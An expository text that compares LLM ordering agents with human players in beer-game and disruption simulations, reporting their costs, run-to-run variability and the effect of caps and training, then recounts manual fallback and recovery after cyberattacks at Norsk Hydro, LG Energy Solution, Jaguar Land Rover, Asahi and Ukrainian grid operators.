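In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed uncertainty about the pattern of demand by telling all 44 students that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases of beer a week, with each number equally likely. They left this on the board throughout the game. In theory, each player should then pass on the orders that come in, but orders still became more variable at 82 per cent of the links between firms. An extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. All 44 students gave less weight to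 beer on order than to beer in stock.

Experience and information helped only a little. In an informal session with 20 members of a logistics managers' association, many of whom already knew the game, orders became more variable at 75 per cent of the links. Croson and Donohue also showed a second group of 44 students the stock levels of all four firms. In that group, orders became more variable at 69 per cent of the links, and 42 of the 44 students still gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

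### AI agents against student teams

In May 2026, Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents. Each agent saw its own stock, unfilled orders and latest delivery, and then chose an order. For comparison, the researchers used the results of 12 cohorts with more than 100 Georgia Tech students in total, who had played under the same conditions. The student teams' average cost over 20 weeks was 3,207 dollars. The agents' average costs were:

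| Model running all four firms | No extra measures | With a budget cap | With a budget cap and shared customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | 652 |

The best configuration cost 80 per cent less than the average student team. (The text of the paper calls this model Qwen-3 4B, but one results table lists it as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

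A few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The researchers left out one team with costs of 208,920, but four of the remaining 11 spent more than 4,700 each. The best configuration saves 80 per cent compared with the students' average, but 62 per cent compared with the median team, which spent 1,735. The best student team spent 696, only slightly more than the best agents' average. GPT-5 mini without extra measures spent a third less than the students' average, but seven of the 11 teams spent less than it did.

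The agents' results also varied between identical runs. The standard deviation of total cost ranged from 13 per cent of the mean for GPT-4o mini to 46 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent model, but it ran up some of the highest costs, reliably more than twice those of the students. In a longer game of 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 over 30 runs but reached 8,644 in the worst run.

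Two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 per cent of cases. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues explain in an earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, that these models did not give their decisions in the required format. A formatting error is a different problem from bad judgment about stock, and software can detect it immediately.

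Stronger models have since appeared, including those in the typhoon experiment below, so the costs in the table are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The variation between runs is still a reason to test newer models in the same way.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for variation between repeated runs of the same game. They take one week, such as week 15, and compare the order that a firm placed in that week across all 30 runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance across runs grows from one firm to the next up the line, or from one week to the next at the same firm. Between neighbouring firms, they measure it as

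variance across runs of the firm's order ÷ variance across runs of its customer's order

A ratio above 1 means the differences between runs have grown. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, but the factory's differed widely.

When demand also differs between runs, the total variance of an order has one part that comes from demand and another that remains when demand is held fixed. Long and colleagues call the amplification of this remaining part "decision bullwhip". Suppose a factory's average order in a given week is 20 cases under half of the possible demand patterns and 40 under the other half. Differences in demand then contribute a variance of 100. If the orders also have a standard deviation of 15 between runs with the same demand, the agents' own decisions contribute another 225. Better sales data can reduce the variance from demand but does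 little to reduce the variance from the agents' decisions.

To isolate the agents' effect on orders, Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences were larger further up the supply chain and grew over time.

Their simplified mathematical model explains how small inconsistencies become large ones. It uses the same reasoning as the lower limit on the ordinary bullwhip effect, but starts from random changes in each agent's stock target. If the target covers three weeks of demand, and the forecast puts 20 per cent of its weight on the latest order, each firm multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least 2.6 and adds variance of its own. If every agent's target varies at random with a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 cases, and the factory's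 at least 7.5.

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, but the extreme orders remained. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy that the most frequent answer could reveal.

Voting among a model's answers removes stray ones, but it doesn't make the model any better at counting goods on order. In an invented example, a shop's shelf is empty but 30 cases are on the way. The model counts those cases and orders 10 in 48 per cent of its answers, and leaves them out and orders 40 in the other 52 per cent. A vote among 100 answers will still choose 10 nearly a third of the time, so two runs can easily produce different orders. If 70 per cent of the answers were 40, the vote would consistently choose the wrong order.

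### Budget caps and further training

A budget cap limits what an agent can do without changing how it decides. Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. An agent that was out of stock could still propose a huge order, but the software kept the order within the remaining budget, so the supplier's agent never had to react to the full amount. In the 20-week game, the cap reduced average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 per cent for Qwen-3 4B.

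Further training changes the decisions themselves. The researchers ran groups of simulated games with random demand, compared the costs, and adjusted the model so that decisions from the cheaper games became more likely. They then tested the trained model 30 times on the standard game, in which demand rises from 4 to 8 cases. After training, no firm ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a cap. The results for Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks were:

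| Measure taken | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Costliest of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The cap made the runs about as consistent as training did, but training saved more money. Adding the cap to the trained model improved it only slightly.

Training worked only when one shared model was trained on the results of all four firms. Long and colleagues tried scoring orders by the whole chain's cost and by each firm's own cost. The figures above come from a shared model trained with each order scored by the ordering firm's own costs for the rest of the game. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Firms in a real supply chain are usually separate companies,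 so they would have to pool cost data that they may prefer to keep private.

The cap is much easier to introduce, but this version relied on knowing total demand in advance, which no company does. It also limited spending over the whole game instead of the size of each order. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, and each firm's budget covers twice that, or 368 cases. A panic order for 150 cases in week 8 would fit within that budget and leave the firm with less to spend later.

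### Changing what agents are told

Changing an agent's instructions, as in periodic guidance, had unpredictable effects in the beer game. When Long and colleagues told agents to minimise a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but their results table shows costs rising by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 70 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. A firm that improved its instructions for one model could therefore get worse orders if it reused those instructions with another.

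Extra information had mixed effects too. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs for all four models in the table above, by 7 to 38 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. Showing agents the stock in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, although it is an obvious remedy for people who forget that stock.

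In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) got better results from sharing information. They gave agents the known demand of Croson and Donohue's experiment and ran each configuration 32 times. Both DeepSeek and GPT models produced the bullwhip effect, although their orders varied less than those of human teams. When the agents could see the other firms' stock and unfilled orders, the median variance of orders fell from 18.7 to 11.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9 to 11.9 for GPT-5. The two studies used different models and instructions, so a supervisor cannot assume that either result will apply to another system.

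### Imperfect typhoon warnings

The beer game's jump in demand from 4 cases to 8 is milder than the emergencies for which firms keep people in charge. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested newer models on a harder problem. Their chain has an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers buy an average of 4 units a day.

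On day 11, all four agents receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30. The port authority announces its decision on day 16, and any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer must order on day 11 or 12 to build up stock in time.

A three-day closure leaves the importer about 12 units short, so the expected shortage under the first warning is 0.5 × 12 = 6 units. Joo and colleagues tested simple ordering rules on 1,000 demand patterns and found that the best response was to add half the expected shortage to the importer's orders only. This reduced the average cost by about 1 per cent, whereas adding four times the expected shortage at all four firms more than doubled the average cost. The port does not supply the retailer or the wholesaler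 directly, so when they stock up, they deplete the importer's stock just before its deliveries stop.

The researchers then ran each AI model on 10 demand patterns, with and without warnings. The extra orders below cover the whole chain on days 11 to 15, when, according to the update, the storm is heading for the port.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered after the warning | Change in expected cost due to the warning |
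|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that adds the expected shortage at the importer | 593 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

On average, the warning raised costs in every AI-run chain, and none benefited from it even when the port closed. The increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant and occurred under all 10 demand patterns, but those for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. False alarms, in which the port stayed open, caused 44 to 90 per cent of the losses.

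Sonnet lost the most, although Opus ordered more in response to the warning. Sonnet's agents gave much less weight to goods on order. Its importer counted 27 per cent of them and its wholesaler 13 per cent, whereas the other three models counted between 47 and 90 per cent. While the port was closed, Sonnet's importer ordered about two extra units a day, none of which could arrive until the port reopened. At least one recent model therefore neglects goods on order, as Sterman found people do.

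These mistakes would be hard to catch by reviewing one order at a time. Sonnet's retailer ordered only about one unit a day more than its usual four, for five days. On day 11 it explained that it wanted "a small buffer" against a possible closure. A planner who saw that order and that reason would probably approve the order, and no sensible limit on order size would block it. Only someone who looked at all four firms together and knew that the retailer does not depend directly on the port would see the mistake.

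The experiment used one set of instructions and low reasoning effort, so other settings might produce better decisions. It also had no human players. People might have done no better, since Alibaba's buyers placed larger orders during lockdowns and ran out of stock more often.

Other simulations suggest that agents do not always overreact. Joo and colleagues cite a drug supply chain simulation in which early alerts more than doubled stockpiling by AI buyers, but they also cite a test in which AI models often set a lower alert level than an approaching storm required. They also describe *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025), which simulated a chain of AI agents under several kinds of disruption. Dhar proposed adding an agent to watch for early signs of trouble but did not test it. The typhoon results give reason for caution about this proposal, because an early signal is useful only if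 the agents that receive it respond in proportion.

### A fire at the supplier

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) studied four AI agents that ran a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods, while customers bought about 12 units a period. The software blocked and recorded every attempt to order more than 60 units at once, spend money the firm did not have or exceed its production capacity. In half of the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

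The three models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, rarely broke the limits. The software blocked at most 7 of each model's 288 decisions, nearly all of them orders that the firm could not pay for. Yet the variance of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the supplier it was 13 to 179 times. The agents tended to run down their stock and then reorder in bulk. One retailer's orders were 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. These were all far below the limit of 60, so a supervisor who watched only for blocked orders would not have noticed a problem.

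In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's failed because of technical problems, such as a limit on requests per minute. The system recorded each failure as a zero order and a broken rule. In a real warehouse, the same fault would look like a decision that no stock was needed. Amar now records failed requests separately, and companies that log agents' decisions should do the same.

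Repeating the games changed the conclusions. Amar ran Luna twice in the fire scenario with the same customer demand, and no requests failed in either run. In one game, the supplier's amplification was 8 in the first run and 134 in the second. The fire made almost no difference to the factory's average amplification in the first round, but appeared to increase it about sixfold in the second. Three demand patterns are too few to establish how the fire affects a particular model.

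### Catching a rare order in time

A firm that tests an agent once before using it learns very little about rare failures. If one run in 30 ends in a ruinous order, a single test will miss the problem 97 per cent of the time, and the firm would need about 90 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Even 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Supervisors should therefore ask for the worst result and the number of runs as well as the average.

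Once the agents are in use, a person may notice an extreme order too late. Suppose a wholesaler's agent orders 600 units instead of 60 at two in the morning, and the agents at the distributor and the factory place their own orders in response within minutes. A planner who arrives at eight has three orders to undo, possibly at three companies. A limit of 150 units would have stopped the first order before it reached the distributor. The simulations support using such limits against extreme orders, but not as a substitute for reviewing the pattern of ordinary orders.

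Long and colleagues warn, however, that too tight a cap may prevent agents from responding to genuine shocks. If a wholesaler sells 60 units a week and its only supplier is about to close for six weeks, the right order may be 360 units, and software that checks only the quantity cannot distinguish it from a panic order. In Amar's games, a textbook ordering rule hit the 60-unit limit while rebuilding stock after the fire. Customers still received everything they ordered, though the supplier had stopped production for only three periods.

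Firms can instead refer orders above the limit to a person, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement. Baek and colleagues studied people working with an AI model, but their game had only one product and no other agents reacting to the orders. The person must also respond in time. In the typhoon game, the importer had only two days to place an order that could still help, so an approval that took three days would have had the same effect as a refusal.

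## Cyberattack recoveries and the return to manual control

A planner who reviews an agent's order has a stock figure and a proposal to judge, but after a serious cyberattack a company may have neither. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. If it reaches the order system, staff lose the customer list, the production schedule and the software's recommendations all at once. They then depend on manual fallback, which means running a process by hand when the usual systems are down or untrusted.

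Companies hit by cyberattacks have differed in who disconnected the systems, how much they could make by hand, and how they decided it was safe to restart.

### A night shift disconnects Norsk Hydro

Around midnight Oslo time on 19 March 2019, computers at the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro began encrypting their files. Two hours later, a worker at the company's operations centre in Hungary realised what was happening, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. The worker followed a scripted security procedure and took the whole network offline, including email, payroll and the website.

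Idaho National Laboratory's *PRECUSOR ANALYSIS REPORT* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, gives a different account. An operator at the Magnor plant found a ransom note at about 11.45 p.m. Oslo time. At about 4 a.m., the head of enterprise service management decided to shut down 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, and employees pulled out power and network cables one by one. The two accounts may describe successive steps, in which the worker in Hungary cut the connections and the manager then ordered the shutdown.

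Both accounts attribute the decision to a person, but not to the company's executives. Briggs (2019) recounts in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that the IT staff had already shut down the network when Hydro's information security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are, answered the phone at 4 a.m. If BloombergQuint's version is right, a night-shift worker could halt the computers of a company with 35,000 employees by following a written procedure. This worker had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but for two hours did not know that anything was wrong.

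The shutdown affected far more machines than the malware did. BloombergQuint reports that the attack made 500 servers and 2,700 PCs useless, or about 17 per cent of the servers and 12 per cent of the PCs that Hydro turned off. Most of the outage on the first morning therefore came from Hydro's own decision to shut down. Hydro had reason to do this, since the intruders still had access to the network and could have encrypted the rest.

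Hydro had an early warning when its antivirus software found the intruders' program a few days after it arrived in December 2018, but by then the intruders had already established themselves elsewhere in the system. Idaho National Laboratory lists 123 signs that might have been visible before the encryption began and rates 105 of them as easy to notice. But its analysts worked backwards from public information about a known attack. Hydro's staff would have had to pick out the same signs from the ordinary traffic of thousands of computers, without knowing there was an attack to look for.

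### What the plants could make without the network

Later that day, Hydro (2019) announced that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. Power generation and bauxite and alumina production ran normally. The Norwegian smelters, which produce the raw metal, and the plants that remelt aluminium kept up normal production with more manual work. But several plants that roll aluminium or extrude it (push it hot through a shaped die to make parts such as window frames) stopped because they could not connect to their production systems. Hydro reported no safety incidents.

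Most factories could keep running at first because their production equipment was not directly connected to the group's IT platform. Gimnes Are explains in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that they could not do so for long without customer lists or order books. Staff emptied wastepaper baskets and containers to look for printed customer data.

Accounts differ on which equipment the ransomware affected. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, write that it did not directly affect control systems, whereas Idaho National Laboratory lists operators' control screens among the encrypted equipment. Both could be right, because operators' screens often run on ordinary computers while separate controllers run the machinery. A furnace can therefore stay hot after its screen stops working.

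The extrusion plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, normally employs 1,180 people and runs around the clock. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and software tells workers which one to take off the shelf. Without the software, the presses still worked, but technicians did not know what to make. Employees phoned customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. The plant's manager, Michael Hammer, set up old computers from storage to print the orders and bought most of a local office supplier's printers, paper and cartridges. Sales staff, who had no working computers, put on safety gear and carried the printed orders to the presses.

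A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium escaped most of this. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders for a ring binder every Monday morning, so the factory could operate as normal. The timing also helped, because the ransomware hit Hydro in the early hours of a Tuesday, when the printout was less than a day old. If it had struck on a Sunday, the binder would have lacked six days of new orders, changes and cancellations. A plant that copies this precaution should base the interval between printouts on how quickly its orders change.

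Norwegian emergency preparedness regulations require the systems at Hydro's hydropower stations to be separate from the company's IT platform, and the attack did not reach them. Bauxite and alumina production also ran normally, so the regulations cannot be the only reason some operations were unaffected. But the separation they required did not depend on one manager's distrust of computers or on which day of the week the attack happened.

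Retired employees came back to help, but accounts differ on what they did. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machines had become so automated that nobody in the workforce had experience running them manually, and that pensioners offered this expertise. BloombergQuint describes pensioners at Magnor printing and sorting orders. Molland's account would be a clear case of the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, while BloombergQuint's shows only that the plant needed more workers. Molland would not go as far as the headlines that credited pensioners with saving the company.

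Some machines no longer had manual controls, so operators could not have run them by hand even if they knew how. If a press's speed can only be set through a computer, for example, no one can set it while the computer is off. "A few too many buttons are removed," Molland said, and Hydro concluded that it made sense to put some back.

Paper was good enough for some tasks because people could correct the mistakes later. Two days after Hydro's chief information officer, Jo De Vliegher, returned to Oslo, the company had to pay 5,000 employees in Brazil, and banks refused to communicate with it electronically. De Vliegher copied the previous month's payments, removed people who had left, and estimated that the result was about 90 per cent accurate. Hydro could correct a wrong salary the following month, but a customer who received the wrong aluminium profile might have had to stop a production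 line.

### From half capacity to normal output

The extrusion division, Extruded Solutions, suffered most. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22* (2019) describes its workarounds as "challenging and time-consuming". The first two rows of the table are from Adomaitis, writing for Reuters, and the others are from Hydro's updates, such as that of 28 March (Hydro, 2019). The three main units are Extrusion Europe, Extrusion North America and Precision Tubing.

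| Date in 2019 | Three main units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 50% for the whole division | – |
| 25 March | 60% expected for the whole division | – |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | About 90% | About 75% |

One week after the attack, Hydro's smelters were running normally, most extrusion plants were at about three quarters of capacity, and Building Systems was making almost nothing. A company-wide average would have hidden most of these differences and been of little use to a customer waiting for window systems.

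Output also recovered faster than normal working practices did. On 5 April, Hydro said the division's operations were close to normal but that there were "still a lot of workarounds". Billing and reporting ran late, and Hydro postponed its first-quarter results, according to BTW Media, which compiled the company's announcements. A plant can therefore reach 90 per cent of its usual output while its staff work overtime and unrecorded transactions pile up.

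Estimates of how long the manual work lasted depend on the endpoint used. Idaho National Laboratory gives about three weeks in one place and nearly a month in another, and puts full recovery at more than a year. Molland says most of the group went six to eight weeks without computers or mobile phones. When a Bloomberg reporter visited Magnor in September 2019, the plant had still not recovered the software for its production line. It was using a Danish-language copy that a similar plant in Denmark had sent on a flash drive.

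Hydro restarted its computers much more cautiously than it had switched them off. Specialists set up a small zone of machines they knew were clean, then moved others into it one at a time after checking them. Hydro says it reviewed and cleaned every PC and server, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Three weeks after the attack, it had four working PCs in the entire United States. This was case-by-case approval, applied to machines instead of orders. Each computer stayed off until somebody had checked it, so delays reduced production but did not let the intruders back in.

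A restored backup has no record of what happened during the outage. In the jacket shop, the last backup might show 90 jackets in stock and 150 on the way. During a week without computers, the 150 arrive, customers buy 100, and a planner orders 89 more by phone. Afterwards, staff enter the sales and the delivery but forget the phone order. The software counts 140 jackets and proposes ordering 189 to reach its target of 329, when the shop needs only 100 more because 89 are already on order. Even a company that has coped well by hand therefore needs people to check the software's first decisions after the restart, when everyone is tired and glad to have the computers back.

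On 26 March, Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost margins and sales volume in extrusion. Hydro estimated the cost for all of 2019 at 650 to 750 million. Its later summary of the attack gives about 800 million without explaining the difference. Insurers eventually covered much of this. BTW Media counts 216 million kroner of compensation in Hydro's 2019 accounts and 496 million in its 2020 accounts. Hydro's cost figures exclude customers' and suppliers' losses, and they include employees' extra hours only where Hydro paid for them.

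### A precautionary shutdown at LG Energy Solution

LG Energy Solution, a South Korean maker of batteries for cars and energy storage, disconnected much earlier in an attack than Hydro did. It detected an intrusion in the early hours of Sunday 6 December 2026 and cut its networks in South Korea and abroad. All 15 of its plants, in six countries, stopped. The company later said that the malware had not been activated and that it had found no sign that the attackers controlled its factories or had stolen technology (Antoniuk, 2026, *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*).

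LG told the news agency Yonhap that it shut down its systems immediately after detecting signs of an attack. This leaves open whether a person or a program made the decision. Production stopped entirely, whereas Hydro's smelters had kept running.

One likely reason is that the plants depend more on the network. Lim Jong-in of Soongsil University explains in *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories* (Lee, 2026) that office systems in a modern factory analyse data from the equipment and send instructions back, so an attack on the office side also endangers the machinery. Batteries are also hard to make by hand. Temperature and humidity at each stage affect the safety of the finished cell, and a worker cannot manually keep a drying room within a narrow range for long.

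The plants came back in groups. The Korean-language report by 황 (2026), in *LG엔솔, 이틀 만에 생산시설 15곳 중 13곳 재가동⋯中·인니 2곳 남아*, allows a timeline in Seoul time:

| Time | Plants running | Hours since the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 6 December, 7 a.m. | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 7, all in the United States | 32 |
| Monday, 10 p.m. | 10 | 39 |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | 13 | 49 |

Another Korean report, 파이낸셜뉴스's *LG엔솔, 사이버공격에 초유의 공장 셧다운 후 재가동 수순(종합2보)* (2026), gives the starting time. LG applied a security tool to all its systems, and each plant restarted only after it had removed any malware and passed security and safety checks. On 8 December, one plant in China and one in Indonesia were still waiting for their checks, and the company expected them to restart as early as the next day, according to The Korea Times' *LG Energy resumes operations at 13 plants after cyberattack* (2026). The restarted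 plants were not necessarily at full output, and LG gave no production rates comparable to Hydro's.

LG also restarted before it had explained publicly how the attackers got in. Its sister company LG CNS, which runs virtual PCs for several companies in the group, detected a suspected breach the same weekend, and it was unclear whether the two incidents were connected. Checking each plant shows whether malware is present now, but gives less assurance that the attackers cannot return by the same route. That part of the restart decision depended on an investigation that was still under way.

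The brokerage Hanwha estimated that three days without any production could disrupt up to 314.5 billion won of revenue. This is almost exactly three days of LG's average revenue in the previous quarter, so the estimate reflects the company's size more than the damage. Most plants were also down for less than three days. If the last two restarted on Wednesday morning, the 15 plants would together have lost about 26 days of production, compared with 45 in Hanwha's scenario. LG could make up part of the loss by selling from stock and running its plants harder afterwards.

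Hydro disconnected its network after the encryption had begun and needed more than a year to recover fully, while LG disconnected before any encryption and had most plants running in 49 hours. LG had intact computers to restart and Hydro did not, but how much repair time LG saved by disconnecting early is unknown, because nobody knows what the malware there would have done. It might have encrypted every server or failed at the first one. Another battery maker, Varta of Germany, stopped five plants after an attack in February 2024 and took about a month to restart a large part of its production. 황 warns against comparing such cases directly, because the attacks, the damage and the definition of recovery all differ.

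### Jaguar Land Rover and Asahi

After a cyberattack in early September 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut most of its factories in the UK, Slovakia, Brazil and India, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Jaguar Land Rover to Restart UK Factories after Cyberattack Halt* (2025). Production stopped for more than five weeks. The three UK factories normally built about 1,000 cars a day.

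JLR described this as a pause, not a switch to manual work. Its dealers stayed open, but a modern car plant has few manual alternatives. Each car on the line may need a different engine, seat and wiring loom, and software is used to order each part from a supplier in the right sequence. Workers could fit the parts without the software, but they could not coordinate deliveries from hundreds of suppliers with the line by phone.

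JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced on 23 September that the pause would last until at least 1 October, while the company planned a phased restart with security specialists, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the police. Two days later, JLR told the Indian stock exchange BSE that parts of its digital systems were working again (Nakhwa, 2025, *Sections of digital estate up and running, recovery program underway*). JLR's *STATEMENT ON CYBER INCIDENT* says the company was restarting its applications in a "controlled and safe manner".

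Manufacturing resumed on 8 October with engines and batteries, according to JLR (2025). Range Rover production at Solihull followed the next day, and The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover resumes vehicle production following cyberattack* (2025) reported that the remaining lines there would restart the following Monday. The sequence was sensible, because a car line that restarts before the engine plant soon runs out of engines. It also meant a seat supplier had to wait for several other factories to restart before it received an order.

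Suppliers suffered even though their own computers worked. A firm that makes door panels for one carmaker cannot make up for losing that customer by switching to manual work. JLR arranged to pay qualifying suppliers early, and the British government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan. In October 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that assesses the cost of major attacks, estimated that the incident had cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

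The company's sales figures are a less direct measure. In the three months to September, deliveries to dealers fell by about 21,000 vehicles, or 24.2 per cent, from a year earlier to 66,165. JLR (2025) attributes the fall partly to US tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the attack accounts for only some of it.

Ransomware struck Asahi, the Japanese drinks company, on 29 September 2025. The company said it discovered encrypted files at about seven in the morning and cut its network about four hours later. It could no longer process orders or shipments in Japan by computer, so staff took some orders by hand. Its six Japanese breweries had resumed production by early October, but in November the company did not expect logistics to return to normal until February 2026.

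Beer is easier to order manually than cars because cases of the same product are interchangeable, and a wholesaler who phones for 200 cases gives the brewery nearly all the information it needs. But the number of clerks still limits how many orders a company can take. Suppose a company normally receives 10,000 electronic orders a day and has 100 clerks who can each take 30 by phone. It can process only 3,000 a day, so someone has to decide which customers and products come first. The number of clerks then limits the company's output, even if its breweries could produce more.

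### Switching the power back on by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders gained control of the systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to the US government team that investigated. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. The distributors operated with limited automation for weeks afterwards.

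The crews reversed wrong commands that were already in effect, which Hydro's employees never had to do. However, those commands came from intruders rather than from software that had misjudged the situation. The crews also knew the commands were wrong because the power was out, whereas a planner looking for one bad order among a thousand plausible ones has no such signal.

Manual restoration worked because the equipment could still be operated on site and the companies had people who knew how to operate it. It also suited the task, because closing a switch restores supply to thousands of homes at once and the switch then needs no attention until something changes. Cressona's presses, by contrast, needed a new instruction for every order. A grid with fewer field crews, or with equipment that responds only to remote commands, would probably have taken longer to recover.

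Attackers have also targeted operators' displays and safety systems, so a supervisor needs a source of information that does not depend on the network under attack. This may be a phone call from someone at the switch in a substation, or a physical count of the stock in a warehouse.

### Giving software the power to disconnect

Radanliev and colleagues wanted machines to make autonomous decisions during recovery, but in the best-documented recovery, at Hydro, people made the important ones. The decision to disconnect is the easiest to automate. The worker in Hungary followed a script two hours after the encryption began, and a program could have carried out the same steps within seconds. Bainbridge's rule that the response has to be automatic where a failure develops within seconds also supports automating this decision. Lee cites a US Government Accountability Office report that AI has made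 attacks faster and that AI agents can carry out several stages of an attack with little human input, which leaves people less time to react.

False alarms are the obstacle to automatic disconnection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses two days of production when it disconnects and 30 when nobody stops an attack. If it disconnects at every alarm, it saves 28 days for each real attack it stops and loses two for each false alarm. Automatic disconnection therefore reduces lost production only if there are fewer than 14 false alarms for every real attack. Real attacks on any one plant are rare. If one comes every ten years and the software raises a false alarm every month, the plant will lose 240 days to false alarms over that decade and save 28.

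A narrower response allows for many more false alarms. If the software only cuts the link between the office network and the plant, and the plant can run for a day on the orders it already has, a false alarm might lose the plant a tenth of a day. Automatic disconnection would then be worthwhile even with almost 300 false alarms per real attack, provided the narrower cut stopped the attack equally well. This is another advantage of the binder at Lichtervelde, because disconnecting on weak evidence is more reasonable when a plant can run for a while without the network.

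Companies have often had to choose the expensive option of halting operations. Jeffries and colleagues describe how Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, halted all its pipelines in May 2021 to limit an attack on its IT systems. It needed five days to restart safely and ten to regain full operation.

Automatic protection has shut down industrial equipment by mistake. In March 2008, a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia shut down after an engineer updated the software on an office-network computer, the Washington Post reported at the time. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system, and the safety system treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water. The reactor was out of service for 48 hours, although there had been no attack and no shortage of water. Losing two days is acceptable for a reactor because its safety system has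 to react to any sign of danger without waiting for a person, but the operators of a bottling plant would be less willing to accept the same downtime.

The Hatch system was protecting a reactor from overheating, not isolating a network from intruders, so the case is not evidence of how often security software raises false alarms. But it shows why those alarms are hard to avoid. Missing data can result from an attack, a failed sensor or someone installing an update, and the software may receive the same input in all three cases.

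Oversight by exception is a middle option between disconnecting a plant automatically and relying on a worker to notice the problem unaided. The software could announce that it will disconnect the plant in ten minutes unless the duty engineer cancels. If the engineer is asleep, the plant stops, which is usually the safer mistake. An engineer who knows that a colleague's server update set off the alarm can cancel and keep the plant running. This only works if the engineer can find out within ten minutes whether the alarm is real, and if false alarms are rare enough that cancelling has not become a habit.

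Restarting a system is less suited to automation than disconnecting it. Software can disconnect a system on suspicion alone, but reconnecting it requires evidence that the system is clean, its data are right and the equipment is safe. A scanner can check files for known malware, but it cannot count the pallets in a warehouse or see that a worker has an arm inside a machine that lost power halfway through a cycle. Molland stressed that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents. The same machinery is also dangerous when it restarts unexpectedly.

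### Why case reports can mislead

Companies that recover well have more reason to talk about it, and those that go out of business can't describe their manual procedures afterward. Hydro held daily webcasts and press conferences, and experts praised its openness. Some of its executives had feared that the company would fall so far behind on orders that it would go out of business. De Vliegher credits employees who worked overtime and weekends without complaint, and adds that an attack could destroy a company whose employees were unwilling to do so.

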